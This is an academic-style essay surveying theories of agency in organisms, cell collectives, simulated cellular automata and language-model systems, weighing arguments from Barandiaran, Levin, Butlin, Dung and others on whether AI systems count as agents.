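Many of these theorists hold that only a self-maintaining system can have goals of its own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps rebuilding it. (Barandiaran and colleagues call this its precariousness.)
2. Some of the things it could do would therefore keep it in existence and others would not. Which ones do so depends on the organism, whatever an observer may want from it.
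3. This difference provides a standard by which the organism's activity can succeed or fail.
4. The organism regulates its activity by that standard, so the goal of continuing to exist is its own.
5. A machine does not have to keep rebuilding itself to exist. If it fails, it fails by a standard that someone else has set.
6. Only precarious, self-maintaining systems therefore have intrinsic goals.

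The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, expressed the central idea when he wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

A precarious system needs energy to keep existing, not only to operate. A bacterium that starves to death cannot be revived with food. A robot vacuum cleaner is not precarious in this sense, although it might seem to look after itself by returning to its charger. If it gets stuck under a sofa and its battery runs down, it remains intact, and someone can recharge it a month later.

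The step from 2 to 3 is the most doubtful. A bacterium will die without sugar, but it does not obviously follow that it *ought* to find some. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, whereas an organism can fail to do what its survival requires. But a starving bacterium also follows the laws of nature. Mossio and colleagues argue more convincingly that the standard is not arbitrary, because it also explains why the organism and its parts still exist. This is a good reason to single out survival from the other things a bacterium's movements affect. A sceptic could still accept the explanation but deny that it makes anything good or bad for the bacterium.

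A flame's heat helps keep it burning, but few people would say that a flame that goes out has failed. Defenders of the self-maintenance account can answer that a flame has no differentiated parts and does not regulate itself. That explains why we cannot talk about the functions of its parts or about what it does to survive, but it is less clear why having more parts should make ceasing to exist a failure.

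The word "only" is also a problem. If an intrinsic goal is defined as one that arises from what a system needs in order to exist, step 6 is close to true by definition. The more interesting claim is that no other kind of goal could be a system's own. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) makes that claim, arguing that machines have only purposes imposed from outside and that true motivation can arise only from precariousness. But steps 1 to 4 describe how organisms come to have goals, and they do not show that there is no other way. Someone who thinks that training can give a system goals of its own can accept all four steps.

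### Salmon, smokers and hunger strikers

If an organism's own goals all come from its need to stay alive, the goals behind some behavior are hard to explain. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. People smoke, and a few go on hunger strike.

Jaeger and colleagues treat survival as only a lower bound on an organism's norms. Barandiaran and colleagues say more about what the other norms might be. Their definition requires an agent's activity to maintain *some* of the processes that make it up, and in an animal with a brain those processes include habits and patterns of neural activity, which can sustain themselves much as metabolism does. Each cigarette helps to maintain a smoker's habit, and the habit leads to the next cigarette. A hunger striker might likewise be maintaining a political commitment while harming the body.

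This reply works fairly well for the smoker but hardly at all for the salmon, which spawns once and leaves no habit to maintain. The rival "etiological" theory of function, which explains a trait by its past effects, accounts for the salmon easily, because today's salmon inherited the tendency to swim upstream from ancestors that did so and reproduced. On that theory, however, the norm comes from the history of the species, while Mossio and colleagues want to derive it from how the organism works now.

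The reply also weakens the argument from precariousness. A smoker can quit without dying, so a goal that comes from a habit does not depend on the smoker's mortality in the way that argument suggested. And if a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough, a machine might meet the requirement without being anything like a living cell.

### Is everything a cell does an action?

A heart has a function, but it would be odd to say that a heart acts, so an account of functions is not enough to explain agency. Barandiaran and colleagues use the asymmetry condition to distinguish acting from having a function. Under this condition, a cell does not act when substances cross its membrane by passive osmosis, even if the result is just what the cell needs.

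Researchers disagree about whether an organism's internal processes count as agency. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno, a co-author of Mossio's, distinguishes the processes that build and maintain an organism from those that manage its relations with its environment, and counts only the latter as agency. Rosslenbroich and colleagues define agency as all of an organism's autonomous activity, including what it does to maintain its life functions, and conclude that "there is no life without agency." By this definition, a plant has agency when it grows, even if it stays in one place.

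This definition of agency is so broad that any organism with a working metabolism qualifies, so the conclusion is not much of a discovery. The interesting cases are dormant organisms, such as a bacterial spore whose metabolism has almost stopped. Barandiaran and colleagues claim more cautiously that living systems are agents in conditions where they have to regulate their interactions, and a spore can go years without meeting those conditions. Their version also keeps Wong's distinction between what a system does and what happens to it. Rosslenbroich and colleagues blur that distinction by placing digestion and the search for food under one principle.

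### Does it have to be alive?

Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency does not require life. The processes in a self-maintaining network could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. In *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, Schlicht (2018) similarly objects to theories that attribute cognition to all living things and nothing else, partly on the grounds that a theory of cognition should leave room for artificial intelligence.

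Mossio and Bich are more doubtful. They allow that an ecosystem, or a symbiosis between species, might achieve closure, but they consider closure outside biology "highly unlikely", which leaves the possibility open. Barandiaran objects more narrowly that present machines need people both to design them and to keep them in existence. A robot that made and replaced its own parts would weaken that objection. A simulated pattern that maintains itself on a computer would raise the further question of whether the parts have to be physical.

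### Can a computer pick out what matters?

Jaeger and colleagues would not consider such a robot an agent if a computer program controlled it. They argue that computation cannot fully capture how an organism picks out what is relevant to it, and that agency is therefore fundamentally not computational.

They argue first that an organism's surroundings have an indefinite number of features, and that useful signals are scarce and ambiguous. Before the organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is. What matters depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise barely notices this thickness but has to deal with the way water flows around its body.

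An algorithm, by contrast, is a finite set of symbols encoding operations that a general-purpose computer can carry out. Jaeger and colleagues say it exists in a "small world", where its rules have already defined every problem. In an organism, they argue, goals, possible actions and the opportunities in the environment continually reshape one another, so no fixed set of rules can fully describe the process.

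Jaeger and colleagues do not deny that computers can simulate much of this. They argue that an organism is not itself carrying out a computation, and that anyone who says it is has confused a model with the thing it models. Their opponents, the computationalists, hold that agency and cognition are kinds of computation. The strongest version of that view is that a computer could in principle compute any physical process, including everything a bacterium does. Because this is a conjecture, it does not refute Jaeger and colleagues. Their observation that physical processes do not look much like algorithms does not refute the conjecture either.

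Mutual dependence alone does not put a process beyond computation. The number of foxes depends on the number of rabbits and vice versa, and computers model both easily. The argument therefore has to rest on the claim that nobody could specify an organism's possible goals and actions in advance, even implicitly. Jaeger and colleagues say that an algorithm can solve only problems that its rules encode "explicitly or implicitly". If a trained network copes with a situation its designers never imagined, they can say that the solution was implicit in its rules. But one could equally say that a bacterium's response to a new chemical was implicit in its receptors, which evolution had already shaped.

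What a simulation would leave out also matters. A simulated storm gets no one wet, but a simulated chess move is still a chess move. If picking out what matters is more like the chess move, a computer that simulated it well enough would be doing it. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that nothing can be relevant *to* a system that wants nothing, and that a machine wants nothing because its existence is not at stake. This reply relies on precariousness, so it would be just as strong if everything an organism did were computable. It would not apply to a computer-controlled robot that had to keep rebuilding itself to exist.

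## Agency as a matter of degree in cells, machines and groups

The self-maintenance account counts a bacterium as an agent but not a thermostat. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) argues that it is a mistake to look for a line between agents and non-agents. He holds that agency comes in degrees, that any material can support it, and that experiments have to determine how much a system has.

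Levin bases his argument on intermediate forms. He finds it implausible that parents without "true" preferences ever had offspring with them, or that an embryo acquires them overnight. Engineers can also build intermediate forms that evolution did not produce. They have connected living brain cells to robots, and Levin asks how many living cells a robot would need before its preferences became real.

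Nobody has a good answer to how many living cells a robot would need to have agency, but this shows only that the boundary is blurred. Midnight is clearly night even though no exact moment separates day from night. A gradual increase can also start from zero, so a robot with no living cells might have no agency even if a robot with a million of them had some.

### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares agents by the size of the largest goal they can pursue. An agent's "cognitive light cone" contains the states of affairs, near or far in space and time, that it can represent and work towards. The term is modelled on the light cone in relativity, which contains everything that an event could affect or be affected by, given that nothing travels faster than light.

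A microbe that follows a chemical gradient has very little memory and a tiny cone. A rat remembers more and can plan ahead a little, but it cannot care about what will happen in the next town two months from now. A person can spend a lifetime working on the future of the planet, including the time after their own death. In an earlier paper, *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Levin set no upper limit on the cone and thought that AI and other technologies would probably produce selves with much larger cones than ours.

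The cone measures what a system is trying to achieve, not how far it can sense, so a telescope does not have a large cone just because it detects distant objects. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) also distinguishes the cone from the range of physical states that a system could occupy. For example, a message in a bottle may cross an ocean over ten years without trying to get anywhere.

To find out what kind of agent something is, Levin proposes seeing what it takes to change its behaviour:

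- A mechanical clock needs someone to alter its hardware.
- A thermostat needs only a new setting, and the person who changes it need not know how the heating works.
- An animal will respond to rewards and training.
- A person may respond to a reasoned argument.

For systems further down this list, the experimenter needs to know less about their inner workings. Researchers have trained pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, which nobody could do by controlling the birds' neurons one at a time. As with Dennett's intentional stance, the right description is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams therefore attributes too much agency to it, while trying to rewire a pigeon attributes too little.

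A system can rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. A chatbot often changes its answer when a user gives it an argument, which seems to put it near the human end of the second scale, whatever the size of its goals. But Levin requires that the system understand the argument and not merely react to it as a signal, and it is difficult to establish from the outside whether it does.

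### Salamanders, flatworms and xenobots

Much of Levin's evidence comes from groups of cells that achieve something no single cell could represent. When a salamander's leg is cut off at any point along the limb, for example, the cells regrow the missing part and then stop. Levin treats the complete limb as a set point, like the 20°C on a thermostat, and regrowth as the correction of an error.

Levin says most biologists prefer to explain such growth as the outcome of local chemical steps. The salamander's growth is hard to explain by one fixed sequence of steps, because the starting point varies, but it is easier to explain if the local steps include feedback. Levin accepts that anyone who looks closely enough at a decision will find only mechanism, so the disagreement is largely about which description is more useful.

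When experimenters put planarian flatworms in barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells, the worms' heads explode. The worms soon change the activity of relatively few genes and grow new heads that barium doesn't harm. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so they should not have evolved a ready-made response, and their cells don't turn over quickly enough for natural selection among the cells to explain the result. Levin concludes that the cells searched a huge space of possible gene activity and found a solution.

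He also suggests that the cells may have recognised barium's effects as the kind of overexcitation that occurs in epilepsy. If so, they had a much smaller search to do, because evolution had already prepared them for that kind of stress. Generalising to a new cause would still be an achievement, though perhaps a more modest one.

Xenobots are small moving bodies that biologists make from living frog cells. The cells have an ordinary genome but can form a body unlike anything in the species' history, so selection cannot have fitted the behaviour of the whole to that body. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) attribute xenobots' behaviour to how the cells organise themselves, partly through electrical and mechanical coordination. They regard xenobots as a stress test for theories of agency, not as decisive evidence. A xenobot that keeps its shape or its way of moving when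 disturbed may be goal-directed, but experimenters would have to find that it anticipates something to show that it is an agent in their stricter sense.

### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton agree that agency comes in degrees but do not think one scale can capture it. They list seven capacities that a system may have to varying degrees, and call the combination its "agential profile". They do not assign scores. The profiles below are based on their descriptions of each system, and the "little or none" entries are inferences.

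| Capacity | Sponge larva | "Smart" robot vacuum | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of its surroundings, its own state and its possible behaviours | Detects light and immediate threats | Learns a map of the room and measures dust | Represents documents, websites and tool results |
| Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and using resources to reach them | Finds a place to settle | Pursues a clean floor, a goal its maker chose | Pursues mostly assigned goals, and forms sub-goals |
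| Expectation: estimating the value of possible behaviours | Little or none | Little | Can compare options before acting |
| Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour | Swims on or dodges | Switches itself on or off | Chooses which tools to use and how |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | Little or none | Plans a series of steps and checks the results |
| Learning from differences between expectation and outcome | Little or none | Improves its map | Adjusts to feedback during a task |
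| Autonomy: doing all this without outside control | High, with few capacities to exercise | High within one room | High during a task, which a person usually starts |

For example, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might, without instructions for each step, look up show times and reviews, consider what the user liked before, and make the purchase. That requires far more planning than a sponge larva can do. But the larva needs nobody to set its goal or keep it running. The profiles do not show which of these differences matters more, and Chai and Railton would not want them to.

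Their list is most useful for describing what a system can do. It is little help in determining whose goals the system pursues, because assigned goals satisfy the second capacity. The list also doesn't require self-maintenance. A machine could have all seven capacities to a high degree while its owner paid for its electricity and replaced its broken parts. In the list, "autonomy" means freedom from outside control, which is a much weaker requirement than the self-production that Kesić calls autonomy.

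Chai and Railton also apply the idea to companies and public institutions. A company can own property that none of its members own, and it can stay politically neutral while its members hold strong views. Courts can fine it or break it up without assuming it has a unified mind or moral feelings. Chai and Railton think the law could treat AI agents in much the same way, since it is enough that they pursue goals, can follow or break rules, and respond to incentives.

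A city may remember, plan and coordinate, but López-Díaz and Gershenson would also want evidence that the city as a whole regenerates the constraints that keep it going, has its own standard of survival, and senses and acts in ways that its residents' agency does not fully explain. Similarly, building robots does not make a factory autonomous.

Similar disagreements arise over groups of cells. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, Arnellos and Moreno require a multicellular agent to have a regulatory centre, while Newman and colleagues object that this could exclude plausible agents such as placozoans, very simple animals without a nervous system. *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization* (2025), which uses Levin's framework, describes cancer as a disorder in which a group of cells loses its unity.

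### Six measures and what would refute them

López-Díaz and Gershenson want thresholds that biologists could test, partly in response to DiFrisco and Gawne's objection that biological agency has no proper research programme. They distinguish four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints on which its existence depends, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an agent if it also anticipates, meaning that an internal organisation it has produced itself changes how it deals with its environment before the relevant future arrives. It is open-ended if it can go on to change what it senses, what it can do and what matters to it. The conditions do not form a hierarchy, and some systems may meet one without meeting another that seems more basic.

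This is stricter than the definition from Barandiaran and colleagues. López-Díaz and Gershenson place that definition among those that treat mere stability as agency and so risk counting flames and thermostats as agents. The criticism seems unfair, since neither flames nor thermostats meet the definition's conditions.

They propose six measures:

1. The Semantic Closure Index is the share of a system's "interpreters", the parts that connect signals to what the system does, that the system itself makes or maintains. Each part counts in proportion to its importance for staying viable.
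2. Measurement–Control Complementarity is how well sensing predicts later action and action predicts later sensing.
3. The Anticipatory Modulation Index is how much an observer's predictions of the system's actions improve when they include internal variables that stand for possible futures.
4. The Affordance Reconstruction Rate is how often the system gains a new way of sensing and acting that helps it stay viable.
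5. Syntactic Open-endedness is whether the system keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed, finite description would generate.
6. Viability-Corrected Skill Acquisition is how much skill the system gains for what it spends in data, energy, time and development, counting only gains that it makes while remaining viable.

Suppose a robot relies on four equally important interpreters, say a camera, a touch sensor and two motor controllers. If a factory makes all four and technicians replace them, the first index is 0. If the robot learns to build and replace its own touch sensor, and removing the sensor disrupts what the robot does, the index rises to 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

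The third measure is partly meant to make Levin's light cone measurable. An internal variable can predict an action without causing it, so experimenters would also have to disturb the variable, check that the system becomes worse at acting for the future, and rule out general damage as the reason.

No single measure is sufficient. An ordinary engineered controller might do well on the second, and an unstable system could appear to do well on the fourth. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore report a profile, much as Chai and Railton do. They describe the measures as preliminary and have not validated the set as a whole.

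The theory would lose support if the systems it classes as strong agents only ever adjusted settings within a fixed arrangement of sensing and acting, or if disturbing the supposed anticipatory variables had no specific effect on adaptive behaviour. The measures would be too permissive if they gave high scores to self-reproducing bubbles of synthetic polymer, and too weak if they could not distinguish a fixed regulator from a group of cells that reorganises itself after damage.

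The first two tests are good. The bubble test works only for someone who already believes that the bubbles are not agents, since anyone who thought otherwise would take the high score as a discovery. Experiments can show that the measures separate different kinds of system, but they cannot by themselves show that "agency" is the right name for what the measures detect.

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that an AI system may acquire impressive skills without maintaining its own existence or making the parts that give its signals an effect. A language model on its own does not produce or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or effectors, and it has no standard of survival of its own. It may therefore have many of the features on Chai and Railton's list and still fail the test for autonomy. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think this rules out artificial agency. A model could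 become part of a larger machine that regenerates its own parts, and the whole machine would then be the candidate for agency.

### Self-maintaining patterns on a grid

A computer simulation can at least produce patterns that hold themselves together. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for such patterns in Lenia, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, some shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid. Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life, and its rules don't define any bodies, sensors or movements.

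People had already found lifelike moving patterns in Lenia, mostly by searching by hand and watching the screen. Random rules rarely produced any, and those that researchers did find often fell apart when they hit something. Hamon and colleagues automated the search:

1. The program sets a target for the pattern, and over the course of the search the targets become more varied and more difficult.
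2. It places obstacles in the pattern's world. The researchers designed by hand the rule by which obstacles block matter.
3. It runs the simulation and measures how far the result misses the target.
4. It adjusts the update rule and the starting pattern by gradient descent, the same kind of small error-reducing step that trains a neural network.

Varied targets help because a tiny change in the rule can completely change what happens on the grid, and a search aimed directly at one difficult result may make no progress.

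The search found patterns that form, move forward, react to obstacles and stay in one piece. They also withstood disturbances that were not part of the search, including damage to their structure, collisions with other patterns and changes of scale. When the researchers put several together, the patterns kept their individuality, and some attracted one another or reproduced. Hamon and colleagues suggest that one could interpret this as a primitive form of communication, but that interpretation seems too strong.

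"Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search" counts a system as having "sensorimotor agency" if it forms its own body, maintains its individuality and behaves effectively in its environment. The simulated patterns in the paper meet those conditions. They also come fairly close to the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for organisms. A pattern lasts only while its cells keep re-creating it, it changes course when it meets an obstacle, and falling apart is arguably a failure by its own standard. The update rule comes from outside the pattern, but it serves as the simulation's laws of physics, and bacteria don't make the laws of physics they depend on either.

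The patterns resemble organisms least in metabolism. Their world has obstacles but nothing like food, so they don't need to find what they would use to rebuild themselves. Closure of constraints would also require distinct parts of a pattern to maintain one another, and the fact that a pattern keeps its shape under pressure doesn't show that they do. For now, the patterns are better evidence that simple local rules can produce robust, self-maintaining movement than that a computer can contain an organism. Anyone who thinks autopoiesis needs physical parts will say that the patterns only depict an organism, however much the simulation improves.

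### If nothing scores zero

Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is an even more general account. It starts from the observation that anything that persists stays within a limited range of states. A living person's temperature is nearly always close to 37°C. One can describe the usual states as those the system "expects" and measure the surprise of a sensory input as the negative logarithm of its probability. Free energy is never lower than this surprise and is easier to calculate. The system can reduce it by changing its internal states to predict its input better, or by acting to make the input fit the prediction, as a cold person does by shivering. A statistical boundary called a Markov blanket separates the system's internal variables from those outside. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit a similar description, so the principle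 cannot pick out the systems that produce their own boundaries. They would use its mathematics only after independent evidence has shown that a system maintains itself.

Levin is open to the same complaint, because he calls simple feedback circuits the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity and says that a minimal kind of goal-directedness "permeates all of physics". If everything is slightly an agent, calling a cell an agent may seem to tell us nothing.

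A property can be universal and still be informative. Every ordinary object has a temperature above absolute zero, but thermometers are useful because objects differ in temperature and the differences predict which way heat will flow. Differences on a scale of agency would also need to predict something. Levin describes his comparison of agents as only "semi-quantitative", and two laboratories could easily disagree about the size of a flatworm's largest goal.

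In practice he does accept that some things have no agency at all. A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but he denies that it knows which to do, because thermodynamics already explains the flask and studying its supposed knowledge would not help anyone build a better one. By the same test, a ray of light has no goal, although it takes the quickest path from air into water. His claim about the whole of physics is hard to reconcile with this test, and he could drop it and lose little. He says that researchers can explore his hypotheses about cells without accepting that minds are everywhere.

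Levin's main defence of the approach is that it leads to experiments. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) also defends it as testable and as a way to discover new capabilities. One example is gene regulatory networks, sets of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually assume that changing such a network's behaviour requires altering its genes or their connections. If the network might learn, researchers could try giving it a series of stimuli instead. They have found several kinds of learning, including learning by association, in models of these networks. Levin hopes that doctors could eventually use timed pulses of drugs as the stimuli.

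That idea is useful, but it does not depend on calling the network an agent. A researcher could ask whether past stimuli change its later responses. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make a more limited case for goal-based explanations. They argue that these can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step explanations, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but may leave something out. Levin's standard is efficient prediction and control, so a direct comparison would be more persuasive than a list of discoveries. Two teams could take the same gene network, one training it and the other rewiring it, and compare how much each had to know to get the same result.

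## Whether today's AI systems count as agents

Someone who asks an AI agent to book a hotel is dealing with a file of weights, a conversation that began a minute ago, a helpful character with a name, and a larger system with a memory and a web browser. Any of these could be the agent, and they do not all pass the same tests. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that it is hard to tell what "the system" is in the case of GPT, the family of OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. The text keeps changing, the operations that transform it are fixed, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

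### Four candidates

The weights are the weakest candidate for agency. GPT-3, which Barandiaran and Almendros use as their standard example, passes a text through 96 processing blocks to select each new token from a vocabulary of 50,257. This process doesn't change the weights, however many conversations the model runs.

A running conversation does change, because the text gets longer. The text is also all that carries over from one token to the next, apart from any intermediate results the software saves, which it could recompute from the text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to remember what he is doing. He can pursue a goal as long as he has the notes, and a conversation can arguably do the same until it ends.

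The character is a separate candidate because one model can play many characters. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, describes a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. At each step, the software collects a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, and prompts a language model for the character's next action. It then carries out that action in the town and records the result. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event. Smallville has 25 agents if each character counts as one, but only one if the agent is the model's weights.

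The last candidate is the whole working system. Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that developers use to turn a language model into an "agent": longer memory, planning, checking its own output, tools, and interaction with other models. The resulting system can, for example, remember last week's instructions or delete a file, which the weights alone cannot do.

One could draw the boundary even wider, to include the engineers and power stations that keep the system running. This larger system would maintain itself, but people would do most of the work, so it would resemble a company that owns a language model more than an artificial agent.

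### Learning what pays off later

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. Both kinds of system meet an older criterion from the philosopher Fred Dretske, because they learn to give different outputs for different inputs. Butlin adds that an agent must be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.

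Suppose a program plays a game in which it can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or pick up a key worth nothing and use it to open a chest worth 10. A program that learned only from immediate rewards would take the coin. Reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour to increase the total reward, so the program can learn to pick up the key. A program that learns to label photographs cannot learn anything similar, because its label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

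*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) concludes that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Butlin also argues that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. Such a system represents what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be. For example, the fact that a key opens a chest counts in favour of picking up the key, and the system acts on that fact.

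*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to inferring agency from how a system was trained. It compares calling a trained policy an "agent" to a detective calling a random suspect "criminal". The word "agentic" would be fair if researchers examined the policy's internal workings and found, for example, that it planned several moves ahead to increase the number of diamonds it expected to have. The post treats "policy" as the neutral word to use until there is such evidence.

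A policy that does not look ahead can still meet Butlin's criterion, because it picks up the key as a result of what doing so led to during training. But this makes agency depend partly on the policy's history. If a random number generator happened to produce an identical policy, it would behave the same way without having learned anything.

Language models fall between these cases. They first learn to predict text, and during that stage a model's guess has no effect on the next passage it sees. Many then go through reinforcement learning. According to the slides, Butlin has since applied his criterion to four kinds of system:

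- A basic chatbot without further training is a borderline case. It depends on whether the chatbot learns systematically from what happens within a conversation.
- A chatbot trained on human feedback qualifies, with a reservation. It has learned to choose words that lead to a good answer, but its training rewards single answers and not whole conversations.
- The Smallville characters qualify, because memory and reflection let them learn which actions serve their stated goals.
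- Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones, qualifies without reservation.

The criterion excludes systems whose success comes entirely from their designers' knowledge, and it also excludes a single lucky improvement. The answer also depends on which system is being judged. Reflexion's weights need not change between attempts, so the system that learns is the one that includes its notes.

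Butlin does not claim that these agents have desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he finds, although he sees nothing good in having them on. The urge explains what the man does but seems to give him no reason to do it. Butlin thinks human desires differ from such an urge because people revise them in light of their other desires and their experience. The Smallville characters reflect on their memories but not on their goals, which their designers fixed.

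### Starting, reaching and giving reasons

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency as a profile, as Chai and Railton do, but with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness means seeking or maintaining certain states in many different situations.
- Autonomy means starting to act without someone else's intervention and, at a higher level, learning about the world and developing new goals.
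- Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's help.
- Planning means making decisions that depend on one another to reach a goal, perhaps a distant one.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons.

Pursuing a goal is the only thing a system must do to be an agent at all. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock things over, but it would not be an agent, because it would not be pursuing a goal.

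Dung says that language models on their own lack autonomy, because they do nothing until they receive a prompt, and lack efficacy, because they only produce text for someone else to act on. Dung accepts the awkward consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency, though they are still agents and score highly on every other dimension.

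Both conclusions about language models can change even if the weights stay the same. If software carries out the model's commands without needing approval, the system affects the world directly. If the system also runs continuously, it resembles the computer-controlled characters in a video game, which Dung regards as minimally autonomous.

It is less clear whether such a system could be *highly* autonomous. Dung thinks a system that depends on built-in knowledge is still largely under its designer's control, while one that learns about its surroundings is more autonomous. A language model learned nearly everything it can do, but mostly before anyone used it. The model counts as quite autonomous by this standard if pre-training is like going to school, but if pre-training is like inheriting instincts, only what the model learns during use counts toward its autonomy.

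Dung also says that complex models trained only to predict text are goal-directed, because the goal of accurate prediction is the best guide to what they do. This is hard to reconcile with Dung's claim that a pocket calculator does not have the goal of correct arithmetic because there is no state that it continually seeks out. Similarly, a text predictor does not steer conversations towards easy subjects to improve its accuracy. Butlin's distinction seems to handle this case better.

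Dung has a stricter standard for intentionality than Butlin. A system that works out the value of possible outcomes is choosing in a goal-directed way, but Dung doubts that this amounts to having reasons. Dung proposes that a system has reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Wong describes a related test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom an action is intentional if the agent can say why it acted. Chatbots are very good at explaining their actions, but researchers would need to compare an explanation with what happened inside the model to find out whether it describes what led to the action or was made up afterwards.

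*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead proposes a single essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. This definition allows for artificial agents. Chai and Railton say that models built like today's can answer "What if?" questions, though their counterfactual reasoning is still relatively shallow. A shallow model might be enough for agency, since people often choose a restaurant without thinking far ahead.

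### No self to maintain

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three biological conditions to language models and reach a negative verdict.

On individuality, people build the model, keep it running and set up its environment, and its actions have no direct effect on the model itself. On normativity, nothing in the model deteriorates when it gives a bad answer. The standard that shaped it, the measure of error used in training, is external to its operation.

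They also point out that a model does not notice its mistakes until someone asks it to look for them. This is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, developers now often build planning and self-checking into models. The more important part of the argument is that a model has nothing at stake in getting a sum right, which would still be true if it corrected its own arithmetic.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach only a partly negative verdict on interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, and they compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But each output becomes part of the next input, so a carefully built agent can reshape the slope as it goes. This makes it more of a source of its own behaviour, though they think it still lacks norms to guide that behaviour.

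They describe a language model as a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. They would therefore call booking a hotel an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does it, and use "task" for both. This vocabulary is useful, but it follows from their conclusion and isn't evidence for it.

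They concede that language models with the right additions may already count as "autonomous agents" if the term means automatic systems that are efficient at a series of tasks. They also accept that it is hard to deny language models agency if the mind is a system for drawing inferences from representations of the world. Such a system can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella, even if it has no hand to pick one up.

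In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), Johannes Jaeger reaches a similar verdict about every algorithm. Besides the arguments about self-production and ill-defined problems that he makes with his colleagues, he points to the separation between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines. A cell has no such division, because the molecules that carry instructions are part of the machinery those instructions help to rebuild. Jaeger concludes that AI systems can mimic agency but do not have it. The contrast is real, but a program's portability does not by itself show that the program cannot act. Jaeger needs the self-maintenance account to reach that conclusion.

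### The actor and the part

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as a model playing a character. Words like "wants" and "believes" then describe the character and need not be literally true of the model.

On this view, the model has not even settled on one character. A person playing Twenty Questions picks an object at the start, but a model can give answers that fit its earlier ones with no object in mind. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may reveal a different object that fits equally well. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest a similar experiment, in which a user asks the model to think of a number and keep it secret. The result again depends on which candidate is tested, because a system that can save a private note can write the number down and stick to it.

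The slides describe a test from Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, who wrote *AI Wellbeing*, for whether the character is only a puppet. Under this test, something has no mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does, as a puppeteer's do for a marionette and an author's do for a character in a novel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are not puppets in this sense, because no designer has beliefs about each particular output.

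This test is a problem for anyone who uses role play to argue that there is no agent at all. The character is a puppet only if the model has beliefs and desires about what the character should do, and those would make the model itself a good candidate for agency. If the model has no such beliefs and desires, the character can't be dismissed as its puppet.

Shanahan and his colleagues think role play can cause harm. If a model playing a character can send emails, the emails are real, and it may matter little to the recipients that the model was playing a role.

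### What memory and tools change

Some of these arguments concern models that can only answer prompts. Dung's verdict on autonomy and efficacy is explicitly about language models without additions, and the role-play view started with chatbots. Much of what Dung says about ChatGPT doesn't apply to an agent that works for days, has a memory and is allowed to run programs. Such an agent could also play a more stable character, because its notes can settle details that an ordinary chatbot would leave open.

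Barandiaran and Almendros base their account on GPT-3 but also consider memory and tools. They think these additions strengthen asymmetry but do little for individuality or normativity. Longer runs do not change that, because an agent that works for a month still does not make its own chips, and its weights remain intact if it fails.

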